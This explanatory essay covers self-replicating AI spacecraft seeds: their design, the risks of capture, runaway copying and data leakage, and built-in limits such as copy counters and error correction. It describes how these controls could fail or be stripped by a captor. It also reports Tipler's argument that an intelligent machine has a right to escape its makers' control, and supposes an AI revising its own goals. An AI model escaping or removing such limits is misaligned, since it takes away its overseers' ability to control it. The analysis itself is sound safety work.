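# Capture and misuse of a self-replicating AI seed sent into space

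## What a self-replicating AI seed is, and what capture means

A self-replicating AI seed is a proposed kind of spacecraft that would carry an advanced artificial intelligence, a stored set of designs, and enough equipment to start building copies of itself from the rock, ice and gas at its destination. The idea is attractive because the sender (the people or civilisation that launches the seed) pays for only one machine, and its descendants do the rest of the exploring or building. Scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1970s, partly as an engineering problem and partly to ask why no such machines from elsewhere have been found here.

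No self-replicating AI seed exists, so claims about one are calculation at best, and often conjecture. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that civilisations able to send seeds would want to. He grants, though, that humanity has no system that can replicate or repair itself off Earth without supplies from home, and no way to launch anything on an interstellar mission. He guesses that the necessary industry is 50 to 200 years away. Even Ellery (2022), who calls the technology imminent in *Self replicating probes in SETI*, describes it as still under development. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies, a volunteer group in London, lists papers, articles and an artist's picture on its *von Neumann AI Probe* project page.

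Capture means that another party takes control of a seed against the sender's wishes, by seizing the craft or by taking over its software or command link. When an ordinary probe is captured, the sender loses only that probe, but a seed also carries the instructions for making more seeds, which it needs to replicate itself.

### How a machine copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He had noticed that living things reproduce without getting simpler each generation, even though machines that build machines seemingly should get simpler. A machine tool is normally more complicated than anything it makes, because it has to contain both the plan of the product and the means of carrying it out.

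His answer has four parts:

- a constructor, which takes a coded description of any machine, gathers parts from its surroundings and builds that machine;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which switches the constructor and copier on in the right order;
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller together, which von Neumann pictured as a long tape.

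Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, lay out the cycle in modern terms. The controller first has the copier turn the description into two identical descriptions. It then gives one of them to the constructor, which uses it up while building a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally it attaches the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the new machine loose. The offspring can now do the same. (Strictly, the parent ends up without a description. If the copier makes three, parent and offspring each keep one.)

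Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. If the description had to include a description of itself, it would never end. Instead, the tape describes only the machinery, and the copier duplicates the tape. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, works the same way by using one piece of text both as a template and as the text inserted into it.

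Von Neumann then added a fourth device, D, which can be anything. If its design is on the tape, every generation builds one. On a seed, D would be the mission's payload, such as the AI, the instruments or the archive. Von Neumann found that a random change to the tape's description of the constructor, copier or controller generally leaves the offspring sterile, while a change to the description of D produces a machine that reproduces normally and passes the altered D on to all its descendants. A captor who can write to the tape can make the second kind of change on purpose, and the copying machinery will reproduce it just as accurately.

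Von Neumann's theory left out most of the engineering. His machine only assembles finished parts, which it has in unlimited supply, and he set the question of fuel aside. A real seed has to mine and refine materials, make parts and generate power. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a replicating system can supply without outside help. His theory doesn't cover how to achieve closure, so a spacecraft designer has to work that out.

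### From the theory to a spacecraft

People often call these craft "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann connected his machines with interstellar travel. They credit Michael Arbib, who proposed self-reproducing probes in 1974 and asked in the same passage what would happen if the probes started to mutate.

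Freitas (1980) made the first serious calculations for a self-replicating probe in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. He started from Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design for an uncrewed fusion ship that would fly past Barnard's star, and enlarged it so that it could stop at its destination and unload a factory. The ship would weigh about 10.7 million tons fully fuelled. Its replicating payload, which he named SEED, would weigh 443 tons.

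SEED lands on a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet, along with a 412-megawatt power supply from the starship. It brings nine types of robot, including miners, chemists, metallurgists and assemblers, which spend 500 years building more of the same kinds of equipment. The mass grows by about 1.3 percent a year, doubling roughly every 54 years. By the end, the initial 443 tons have become a factory of 346,000 tons. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new starship with a new SEED inside. Growing first saves time because SEED would otherwise need 390,000 years to build the ship.

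Freitas also calculated what SEED could do if it were left to grow longer, which he presented as an opportunity. After 1,000 years of growth instead of 500, the factory could in theory build three starships every two years. After 1,500 years, it would use up the whole moon in 33 years. The machinery is the same in all three cases. Only the date when growth stops differs, and a fault or a captor could change that date.

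Six memory stores hold the description, each with the complete plans for the starship, SEED and factory. Three stay near the factory, where the computers compare two of them and check the third if they disagree. Robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon as backups. Before a new ship leaves, the factory copies the plans into six blank stores. This step is a physical version of von Neumann's copier, so no store needs to contain a description of itself. Freitas estimated that each store holds about 9 × 10¹² bits, using a rule of thumb of 10,000 bits per kilogram of machine. In the 1980 design, the six stores weighed 54 tons. One store's data, a little over a terabyte, now fits on an ordinary portable drive, so if his rule of thumb is anywhere near right, a captor could take the plans without taking the factory.

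These are extrapolations, and Freitas made clear that they were not blueprints. He scaled most of the masses up from Daedalus, filled gaps with the mix of raw materials that the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, and assumed roughly a tenfold improvement in technology. Hein and Baxter (2018) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that he gave no details of the AI that would run the system. The report of a NASA summer study from the same year, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), *Replicating Systems Concepts*, describes a self-replicating factory for the Moon.

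Ivliev's seed is about 44,000 times lighter than Freitas's. He assumes a mass of 10 kg and a speed of 1 percent of the speed of light, which gives a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. The sunlight crossing a square kilometre of space near Earth delivers that much in about nine hours. This is a modest amount of energy, but the 10 kg is a nominal figure with no design behind it, and the calculation covers only getting up to speed. Braking would take more energy, and is a large part of why Freitas's ship is so big. Freitas thought that a SEED of under 2,000 kg would need miniature machinery well beyond the technology he assumed elsewhere.

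The AI may not fit either. Hein and Baxter estimate that an AI probe in the 2050s would weigh 260 tons: 40 tons of computers, 100 tons of solar cells, 100 tons of radiators to shed the heat, and 20 tons of everything else. If computers keep improving at the rate they assume, the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090. They also assume that the AI needs as much computing as a simulation of a human brain. Today's models don't simulate brains, so 260 tons could be far too high.

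A lighter seed is easier to capture, since a thief could carry 10 kg in a suitcase but could not quietly remove a 443-ton factory. Light seeds can also be sent in large numbers. Ivliev imagines sending one to each of some 10,000 nearby star systems, where each seed that succeeds makes two or three more from local material, leading to between a million and a billion nodes after a few million years. In his scenario, the sender keeps a kill switch, meaning the authority to terminate every node, and capture puts that authority in doubt.

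### Which probes would replicate

Not every AI probe is a seed. Hein and Baxter sort the proposals into four types by what the craft has to do:

- The **Explorer** carries out a science mission that its builders defined in advance, in a star system they have already studied from afar. It can manufacture spare parts to fixed designs, but it does not copy itself.
- The **Philosopher** devises its own research programme on arrival. It may use local material to build smaller probes, or replicas of itself to send on to other stars, so replication is an option.
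- The **Founder** prepares a place for people to live, possibly by altering a whole planet. Hein and Baxter expect it to use some form of self-replication for certain, because of the amount of infrastructure it has to build.
- The **Ambassador** handles first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence. Replication is not part of that job. An Ambassador AI might ride on an Explorer or a Philosopher, though, and aboard a replicating Philosopher it would be part of a seed.

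That last combination is awkward because it puts the AI meant to meet strangers on the machine the sender would least want them to have.

### What a captor would find on board

We can infer most of a seed's cargo from published designs and the rest from the sender's need to control the craft, though nobody has written a cargo list.

The **weights** are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. If the AI can do original science and manage a factory for centuries, its weights could be worth more to a human captor than the spacecraft.

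The manufacturing designs are a nearly complete guide to the sender's industry, because they have to cover everything the seed cannot find ready-made: how to refine metals, make computer chips, build power plants and assemble the robots that do all this.

A seed needs some way to tell the sender's orders from anyone else's. One way is a digital signature, which the sender makes with a secret key and the seed checks with a public one. If the seed only receives orders, it can carry just the public key, which can't be used to forge orders. But a seed that also has to sign orders for its own offspring must carry a secret key, which a captor might extract.

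**A seed's record of where it came from** could reveal the sender through star maps, flight logs or the direction in which the antenna points home. Hein and Baxter suggest that an Ambassador might disguise its approach path for this reason. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, estimate that a non-replicating alien probe found in the Solar System would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light-years, and a replicating one from much farther away. The finder of a distant descendant would therefore learn little about its origin from where it turned up, and would depend more on whatever record the seed had kept.

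Ivliev's seeds could carry an archive of genomes, embryos, instructions for synthetic biology, scientific models and cultural records. The archive would be meant to preserve a civilisation, but it would also describe that civilisation's biology in detail, presumably including its weaknesses.

### Who the captor might be

The nearest potential captors are human. A rival state, a company or a thief could take the seed while it is still on Earth or within reach of it. They could have a long time to do so, because Freitas suggested a full rehearsal in the Solar System before launch, which takes about 1,000 years in his design. A human captor can probably read the file formats, and has computers that could run the weights and factories that could use the designs.

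An extraterrestrial civilisation could also capture the seed, though no one knows whether one exists. It might be unable to understand anything on board, or so advanced that it would learn nothing from it. It might not bother to capture the seed. Freitas considered the reverse case and expected that humans who found an alien replicator at work on a moon of Jupiter would try to destroy or disable it.

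An attacker can capture a seed through its command link, without physically reaching the craft. Operators already update spacecraft software by radio, and Hein and Baxter imagine transmitting a whole new AI to a distant probe, or having the probe's AI send a copy of itself home. Anyone who can forge the sender's messages on such a link could gain access to the probe, and anyone who can intercept and decode the transmissions could steal the AI's weights. Distance makes a takeover harder to counter, because at four light-years the sender learns of it four years late and any countermand takes four more years to arrive.

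### Three kinds of harm

In runaway copying, a seed or one of its descendants keeps replicating past the point the sender intended, because of a copying error, a design mistake or an AI that has revised its own goals. This can happen without anyone capturing the seed. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought the danger serious enough that advanced civilisations might never build such machines.

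Misuse requires a captor and a working seed. The captor might rewrite the D section of the description so that the factory makes weapons, postpone the date when growth stops, or set the AI to work on the captor's own problems.

Leakage occurs if someone reads what is on board, even if the seed is broken and never runs again. The sender cannot take the information back and may not find out that anyone has it.

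A safeguard against one of these harms can be useless against another. A generation limit, a built-in cap on how many rounds of copying may descend from one machine, could stop a runaway but would not prevent a leak. Encrypting the archive could do that. One harm can also lead to another, since a captor who has read out the description and the weights, and has the industry to use them, can build a new seed without the generation limit.

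## The case for never building one

The case against ever building a seed came out of an argument about extraterrestrials. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humans are the only technological species in the Galaxy, because anyone else's self-replicating probes would be here by now. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. They were trying to explain why we see no sign of aliens, but if they were right that the probes are too dangerous to build, their argument applies to humans too.

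### Tipler's probes

Tipler assumed that any species capable of interstellar radio would also have rockets as good as ours, and within about a century would have a self-replicating machine with roughly human intelligence. In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan edition of his 1980 paper, he argues that the species would need little else to explore the Galaxy. A chemical rocket that swings past Jupiter and then close to the Sun could leave the Solar System at about 90 km/s, or 0.03 percent of the speed of light. It would take more than 10,000 years to reach a nearby star, where it would build copies of itself from asteroids and comets and send them on. The probes would explore the whole Galaxy within 300 million years. If they flew at 5 percent of the speed of light and took a century to copy themselves, each hop of five light-years would take 200 years,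 and exploring the Galaxy would take about 4 million. Both totals are a small fraction of the Galaxy's age, which is more than 10 billion years.

Tipler put the price of the first three probes at about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. The sender pays nothing after that, and the probes carry on even if the sender dies out. A single launch by one civilisation would therefore be enough for probes to reach us. About 10¹¹ star systems are old enough to have produced a civilisation that launched them, but none of their probes are here. Tipler concluded that the chance of any given system producing such a civilisation is at most about 1 in 10¹¹.

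Readers objected at length when *Physics Today* published a summary of the argument. In their letters, published as *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the astronomer Frank Drake estimated that one fast probe would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century. Jonathan Katz wrote that there was no evidence that humans would ever be able to build self-reproducing machines. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, assumed for the sake of argument that the probes would work and asked whether launching them would be wise.

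### Why a prudent civilisation might refuse

Benford pointed out that no copying process is perfect and that cosmic rays would keep altering the machines' instructions. An altered machine might compete with its sender for the raw materials of other star systems, or come home and attack the sender. He thought a careful society might still build such machines but keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years).

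According to *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), a post on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman argued that the probes were too much like viruses to be worth building, and would endanger their makers along with every species they met. At the growth rates they assumed, which were much higher than Tipler's, such probes would by now have started to consume a huge part of the Galaxy's raw material, and we would have noticed. Their explanation for why we see no such probes was that other civilisations had seen the danger and refused to build them. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes the failure they had in mind, in which a mutation leads a probe to wipe out the homeworld, or to escape any limit on its reproduction until its descendants have turned all the matter in the Galaxy into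 more probes.

Tipler had already offered three answers to the fear of losing control. Designers could build the controlling program so deeply into the rest that a copy without it could not reproduce. The probes could found colonies of the sender's own species, and the colonists could destroy any probe that went astray. Or the sender might not mind losing control, because, he argued, an intelligent machine is a person made of metal and has the same right to freedom as its makers. He still held the last view in 1986, when he wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that restricting a machine's reproduction would be no better than restricting a person's because of skin colour.

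Only the deeply embedded program offers a worried sender much reassurance. Colonists can police only the systems they have reached, and a runaway probe may reach the next system first. The appeal to machine rights might persuade a sender to accept being replaced, but the sender would also be making that choice for every other species in the probes' path.

### How many doublings it takes

If one machine has mass m and the available matter has mass M, then machines that keep doubling in number use up all the matter after log₂(M/m) doublings. The table gives this number of doublings for Freitas's 443-ton SEED and Ivliev's nominal 10 kg seed.

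| Matter to use up | Mass (kg) | Doublings from 443 tons | Doublings from 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 52 | 68 |
| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 79 |
| Milky Way | 3 × 10⁴² | 122 | 138 |

Making the seed 44,000 times lighter adds only about 15 doublings before the machines run out of material. Needing particular materials doesn't add much safety either. Most of the Milky Way's mass is dark matter, and most of the rest is hydrogen and helium, but if the machines could use only a millionth of the total, they would run out just 20 doublings sooner.

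Later papers credit Sagan and Newman with a figure of 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations. Doubling each generation would produce about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ probes (2¹⁵⁰), and reaching 10⁴⁷ would require the population to grow about 2.06-fold each time. The difference doesn't affect the objection, because 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ machines of 10 kg each would have nearly 5,000 times the mass of the Milky Way.

These are counts of copying rounds, not years. Freitas's factory doubles about every 54 years, so 122 doublings would take some 6,600 years, but even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Long before the last doubling, the machines in the middle would run out of material, and only those at the edge could still multiply. The edge moves no faster than the ships do, so a galactic runaway would take millions of years at least, as in Tipler's scenario.

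Inside one planetary system, distance gives much less protection. If the machines could use everything in the asteroid belt and nothing slowed them down, a runaway that began there would consume the belt in 52 doublings, which take about 2,800 years at Freitas's rate. A sender who rehearses the mission close to home, as Freitas suggested, takes that risk before any seed has left for the stars.

### Why one failure is enough

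Most copying errors are harmless to everyone else because, as von Neumann found, they tend to leave the offspring unable to reproduce. An error is dangerous when it removes whatever would have stopped the machine but leaves it able to reproduce, and successful copies elsewhere do not offset the harm.

Suppose each act of copying has a probability p of starting a runaway. Over R acts of copying, the chance of at least one runaway is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ, which is roughly pR when pR is small. Making one copy for every star in the Galaxy means an R of about 10¹¹. A failure rate of one in a million, which is excellent for most machinery, would then produce about 100,000 runaways. To keep the overall risk below 1 percent, p has to be below 10⁻¹³.

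Wiley thinks this is achievable, and draws an analogy with cancer. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications needed to explore the Galaxy, yet many people never get cancer. He argues that engineers should do at least as well as evolution, which had no foresight, so the risk of a galactic cancer should be at most about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer. Roughly two in five Americans develop cancer, which would make the galactic risk at most about 4 in a million. He adds that computers already copy and store data with almost no undetected errors, and that even a simple checksum might prevent a mutant probe from ever functioning.

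The comparison shows that 10¹¹ copies is not hopelessly many, though I would not put much weight on the figure of 4 in a million.

The count of 10¹¹ assumes that the probes stop once each star has had a visit, which is the very point in doubt. It also treats a whole replication as a single event, although Freitas's SEED grows about 780-fold before it builds its first starship. If every 443 tons of new equipment counts as a copy, the ratio of the body's count to the probes' count falls from 100,000 to about 130.

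Evolution also had an advantage that Wiley doesn't count and a sender wouldn't have. Today's cancer rates are the result of selection among an enormous number of bodies. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below 10⁻¹³, engineers would have to make about 3 × 10¹³ copies without a runaway. They can run that many tests on computer memory but not on factories, so they would have to rely on a calculation for the whole machine. A cancer also dies with its host, which limits the damage, but nothing similar limits a runaway probe.

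Wiley's other defence is that the probes would be too intelligent to go wrong, because they would recognise an abnormal offspring and deal with it. He argues that if we can't imagine the disaster happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of probes either. But we can quite easily imagine such a group splitting up over a few thousand years, with one faction deciding that it wants more of the Galaxy, and probes could do the same without any copying error.

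Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, prefers nearly the opposite of Wiley's protection. He would store the AI's programs in read-only form, so that the probe can't learn to depart from its instructions. But he also says that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, and that adapting implies learning or evolving. It is hard to see how a seed could have both Wiley's protection and Ellery's in full.

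### What a captor adds

Wiley lists three ways a cancerous probe could come about: a malevolent civilisation releases one deliberately, a reckless one builds it badly, or a very advanced one builds it well and it fails anyway. He then drops deliberate release because neither side of the debate had it in mind. But it can't be dropped for a seed that someone might capture, because a captor can make the seed cancerous on purpose instead of waiting for a one-in-10¹³ accident.

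Suppose error correction has cut the chance of an accidental runaway to one in a billion, while the chance of someone capturing a seed and setting it loose is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, and making the copying a million times more accurate would reduce it by only about one part in a million. Each successful replication also puts another seed somewhere a captor might find it, so the risk of capture grows as the mission succeeds.

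A captor might also want something more specific than runaway growth, such as machines that hunt down and destroy life, like the self-replicating Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. The Berserker hypothesis is that such machines explain why we haven't detected signals from other civilisations, because they kill every civilisation soon after it discovers radio. Humans have been broadcasting for about a century and are still here, which counts against Berserkers close by but not against distant ones that our signals haven't reached yet. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) argues that two civilisations that know nothing of each other face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. If they play only once, each does better by destroying the other. That holds only if a first strike is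 likely to work and nobody else will punish it, and a civilisation that knows nothing about its neighbours can't be sure of either.

Anyone who wanted to build a Berserker could save a great deal of work by starting from a captured seed, which can already travel, mine and multiply. The sender might be attacked even if nobody altered the seed. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) imagined a civilisation that finds a harmless replicating probe, decides it will eventually mutate into a Berserker, and sends its own machines to wipe out whoever launched the probe.

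Capture adds the most danger when the captor could operate a seed but could not have invented one. A human state or company fits that description better than an ancient civilisation does. A captor that can rewrite a seed's description and run its factory may be able to design a replicator without help, in which case the sender's restraint achieves little.

### Whether anyone would hold back

Ellery doubts that fear would stop anybody. He thinks replicating machines are so useful that it hardly matters whether a civilisation might decline to develop them. They could scout ahead of a migration, claim territory before rivals do, or help a species survive the loss of its planet. The only reason he gives not to launch is indifference to new knowledge, and he says every civilisation would have to share that indifference.

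That leaves out the reason Sagan and Newman gave. Ellery argues that error correction removes the danger, so his case for the probes' usefulness depends on his case for their safety. He wrote in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), his introduction to a journal's special issue, that preventing runaway copying requires several layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

In ordinary industry, output depends on labour, capital and knowledge. A self-replicating factory supplies its own labour and builds its own capital from cheap raw material, so Ellery concludes that its output depends on knowledge alone. If he is right, a captor who copies the knowledge in a seed's description gains nearly all of the sender's capacity to produce.

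His doubt is reasonable as a prediction about behaviour, though. One reader of the 2012 Centauri Dreams post replied to Sagan and Newman that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, and people built tens of thousands of them. But people often build things they would have been wiser not to build, so predicting that someone will build seeds doesn't justify building them.

The 2025 Ellery paper also gives a moral reason to hurry. If the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people, each second of delay in settling it means the loss of about 10¹⁴ potential lives. The figure comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, but Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By his reasoning, anyone concerned about those lost lives should wait as long as it takes to make the machines safe.

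Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled replication is dangerous, but argues for controlling replication rather than forgoing it. He expects a strategic AI to insist on slow copying that others can audit, and he thinks partial replication would be enough, limited to local repair, spare parts and an occasional new probe. His proposal is the most serious alternative to never building a seed, because it keeps much of the benefit without the unlimited growth that makes the numbers so alarming.

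In Ivliev's own scenario, which he calls bounded growth, each seed produces two or three offspring. His 10,000 seeds would reach a million to a billion nodes in 4 to 17 generations, and would use up the Galaxy if they kept multiplying at that rate. He assumes that a decision to stop and the sender's kill switch would limit the growth, but a captor would try to remove both.

### Why nobody's probes are here

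Tipler took the absence of probes as a sign that nobody else exists, while Sagan and Newman attributed it to restraint. If Sagan and Newman are right, a human sender has some reason to think that others examined the idea and rejected it. But their explanation requires every species able to build such probes to hold back, because one exception is enough to fill the Galaxy. The writer David Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness holds that alien species will not all behave alike.

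Wiley roughly estimates how many probes are in the Solar System today by multiplying the number of societies that have ever arisen, including colonies (10⁵ to 10¹⁰), by the fraction that launch replicating probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each one sends (1 to 10) and the share of the Galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). The result is between 100 and 10¹¹. For restraint alone to bring this below one, fewer than one society in 1,000 could launch probes at the low end of his ranges, and fewer than one in 10¹¹ at the high end. Even at the low end, societies would have to agree to a remarkable degree, though his inputs are guesses.

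The agreement would be less surprising if every society made the same calculations and saw the same danger, or if an early civilisation stopped the rest. According to Tipler in The New York Review of Books, Sagan thought an advanced civilisation would prevent intelligent machines from spreading. But policing the Galaxy would seem to require machines in most of it, and we would then have to explain why we don't see them.

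Rarity explains the empty sky more simply than restraint does. If technological species almost never arise, there is nobody to show restraint, and the empty sky is not evidence about whether seeds are safe. Ellery drew this conclusion in 2022.

Replication may also be harder than either side assumed. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) gives the example of furnace linings. A probe that makes metal needs furnaces with linings that survive the heat. Pressing parts from metal powder avoids melting, but making the powder by this route still takes long, hot furnaces, which also need linings. Problems like this could delay a seed for a long time, though it would be odd if they stopped every civilisation for billions of years.

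Other researchers suggest that the probes did not last long. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that mutant probes would prey on the others and slow the expansion. Wiley replies that predators starting from one point would struggle to catch prey already flying outwards in every direction. Duncan Forgan later modelled these predators and prey, and according to Ellery, their numbers rose and fell before settling, with plenty of prey left to spread. Axel Kowald argued that copying errors would build up until the probes stopped working. Accurate copying would prevent that, so a sender that protects its probes better against mutation can rely less on them eventually failing.

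Or the probes may be here but undiscovered. Orbiters have photographed the Moon at a resolution of about half a metre without finding an artefact, but lava tubes remain unexplored. Ellery notes that spotting human-scale objects on the roughly 10,000 candidate carbon-rich asteroids would require images at 10 centimetres per pixel. By 2025 he was arguing that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. If so, the absence of such traces is much weaker evidence for what he inferred from it in 2022.

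Freitas pointed out in 1983 that the observations exclude only civilisations whose technology is greedy, cancer-like and easy to see. A few quiet probes could go undetected, but astronomers would have noticed a runaway replicator that had consumed much of the Galaxy. The survival of the Solar System is weaker evidence against runaways than it seems, because if one had come through before humans evolved, we would not be here to observe it. Observations of other galaxies avoid that bias, and Ellery reports that no search has found a galaxy with the infrared glow that machines around every star would give off. Either such galaxy-wide growth is rare, or almost no civilisation has built a machine capable of starting it.

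## The case for limits built into the machine: copy counts and copying errors

A sender who wants seeds despite these dangers could build a limit into each one. Alex Ellery, who is trying to develop a self-replicating machine for the Moon, has worked out the most detailed proposal. He could stop runaway copying on the Moon by cutting off supplies, but a probe at another star gathers its own, so its limits must be built in. He would have the machines count the rounds of copying and stop at a fixed number, and he would protect the description they build from against changes as it is copied.

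### Counting copies with a shrinking tail

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) based his generation limit on human cells. Our chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that code for nothing. Each time a cell divides, it fails to copy the last 50 to 200 letters of this DNA, and after about 50 divisions the telomeres are so short that the cell stops dividing. Biologists call this the Hayflick limit.

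Ellery's machine keeps its description in magnetic core memory, an old technology in which each bit is a small magnetic ring threaded on wires. A tail of blank rings leads into the description, with one ring for each round of copying that the sender allows. A round has four steps:

1. The machine physically removes one ring from its own tail.
2. An offspring counter sets how many offspring the machine will make in this round, normally two.
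3. The machine builds blank memory for an offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the description into the blank memory.

The machine repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other offspring. When it has no rings left to remove, it can't start another round.

Cells don't need step 1, because a dividing cell becomes its two daughters and no parent remains. A machine survives replication, so if only its offspring had shorter tails, the original could keep making offspring forever. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery described a simpler mechanism in which the copier skips the cell it starts on, but by itself that would shorten only the copy.

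Ellery prefers removing a ring to subtracting 1 from a stored number because he considers it more robust. A stray particle can't put back a removed ring the way it can change a stored number.

Core memory resists radiation, and a machine could make it from lunar materials, but it is bulky. The densest version Ellery considers, in which the wiring fixes the value of each bit, holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, one description, which Freitas estimates at 9 × 10¹² bits, would fill 3.6 million cubic metres, a cube about 150 metres on a side. A designer could put the description in denser memory and use core memory only for the tail. The copier would then no longer run through the tail to reach the description, and a fault could disconnect the two.

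If every machine makes r offspring in each round and carries on working, the population after i rounds is

P = (1 + r)ⁱ

If each machine makes two copies per round, the population triples each time. It reaches about 1.6 million after 13 rounds (3¹³), as in Ellery's plan for the Moon, and 282 billion after 24 rounds (3²⁴), nearly three machines for every star in the Galaxy. The cap holds even if the machines copy at different speeds. A slow machine uses up its tail later, but it can't produce any more descendants than a fast one.

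Ellery gives a total of 424 billion machines for 24 rounds, using a formula from *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, an earlier paper he wrote with the computer scientist A. E. Eiben. The formula adds up the populations after every round (3 + 9 + 27 and so on up to 3²⁴), so it counts each machine again in every later round and includes the original 24 times.

The idea of capped replication is older than Ellery's counter. Freitas and Merkle describe two studies from 1980 in which each machine makes a fixed number of copies for a fixed number of generations, after which all the machines switch to useful work. In one variant, each machine makes two copies in one round and then stops, which gives 7 machines after two rounds instead of the 9 there would be if every machine kept copying.

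### How the counter can fail

Ellery found a weakness in his own design. The machine relies on the offspring counter, which could be as simple as a toggle switch, to limit it to two offspring per round. If the switch sticks, the machine keeps building offspring without ever going back to shorten its tail. In the 13-round design, the original has 12 rings left after its first cut. Every surplus offspring would also get 12, enough to produce a family of about 530,000 machines (3¹²). Each family would eventually stop growing as its tails ran out, but the original could keep starting new ones.

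Ellery compares this fault to cancer. Between 85 and 90 percent of human tumours make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and so escape the Hayflick limit. A seed always has a similar ability, because it has to make new rings for its offspring. Removing a ring protects the parent's count, but the length of the offspring's new tail depends on the parent building it correctly. One ring too many would triple the size of that offspring's family.

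The sender could do without the offspring counter by allowing only one offspring per round, and Ellery expects the tail to be reliable in that case. Reaching about the same population would take 38 rounds instead of 24, since 2³⁸ is about 275 billion. But if a machine builds its offspring one at a time, the original machine would need only 38 builds in a row, compared with 48 for 24 rounds of two. Making two per round saves time only if the machine can build both at once.

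As a last resort, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in every machine. If the machine began a third offspring in one round, the virus would attack the neural networks that control the machine. His first idea was for the virus to set all the networks' weights to zero, so that any circuits the machine went on to print would have no working connections. But tiny metal whiskers can grow across gaps in electronics and might restore the connections. He therefore prefers that the virus overwrite the weights with those of a network that only outputs its own weights. Training a network to do that makes it worse at everything else, so the machine could no longer run a factory.

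The virus has three drawbacks. Something has to detect the third offspring to trigger it, and if the offspring counter does this, the fault that causes runaway copying also disables the virus. Because the virus does nothing in normal use, a copying error could break it unnoticed, and every later generation would inherit the broken version. The virus also works only on rewritable weights, so the sender can't lock them in read-only memory.

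### How reliable the limit has to be

Suppose each act of copying has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of producing a machine whose limit doesn't work. After 13 rounds, the expected number of runaway lines is about 0.0016, which means there is roughly a one-in-600 chance of having any. After 24 rounds, the expected number is about 280.

Most of those 280 runaways would appear in the last round, when the machines make two-thirds of all their copies. A trial would give little warning, because at this failure rate there is a 99.8 percent chance that the first 13 rounds would pass without a runaway.

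The failure rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to bring the expected number of runaways after 24 rounds down to 0.01. One limit is unlikely to be that reliable, but two together might be. If a machine has two independent limits that each fail once in a billion copies, both fail together once in 10¹⁸ copies, and the expected number of runaways falls below one millionth.

That result depends heavily on the limits failing independently. If one failure in a thousand disables both limits at once, perhaps because both rely on the same memory, the expected number goes back up to 0.28. Two less reliable limits with nothing in common could therefore be safer than two very reliable ones that share a part. Ellery and Eiben recommend layers of different kinds, modelled on the Royal Navy's air defences, which combine fighter aircraft, long- and short-range missiles, and guns.

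### Keeping the description accurate

The counter is of little use if copying errors can change the instructions for building it. Engineers measure accuracy by the bit error rate, the chance that any one bit comes out wrong. According to Ellery and Eiben, 10⁻⁶ is typical of spacecraft communications, space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹, and 10⁻¹⁵ would be desirable for replicators. Even at 10⁻¹⁵, about one copy in 110 of Freitas's description would contain a wrong bit.

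The simplest protection is to store several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them have an error in the same place. If each copy has an error rate of p per bit, the chance of this is about 3p², so a rate of 10⁻⁶ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹². The table shows what voting would do for a description of 9 × 10¹² bits, assuming that errors in different copies are independent.

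| Copies in the vote | Bit error rate after voting | Wrong bits per description | Faulty descriptions among 282 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 million | all |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 27 | nearly all |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00009 | 25 million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 90 |

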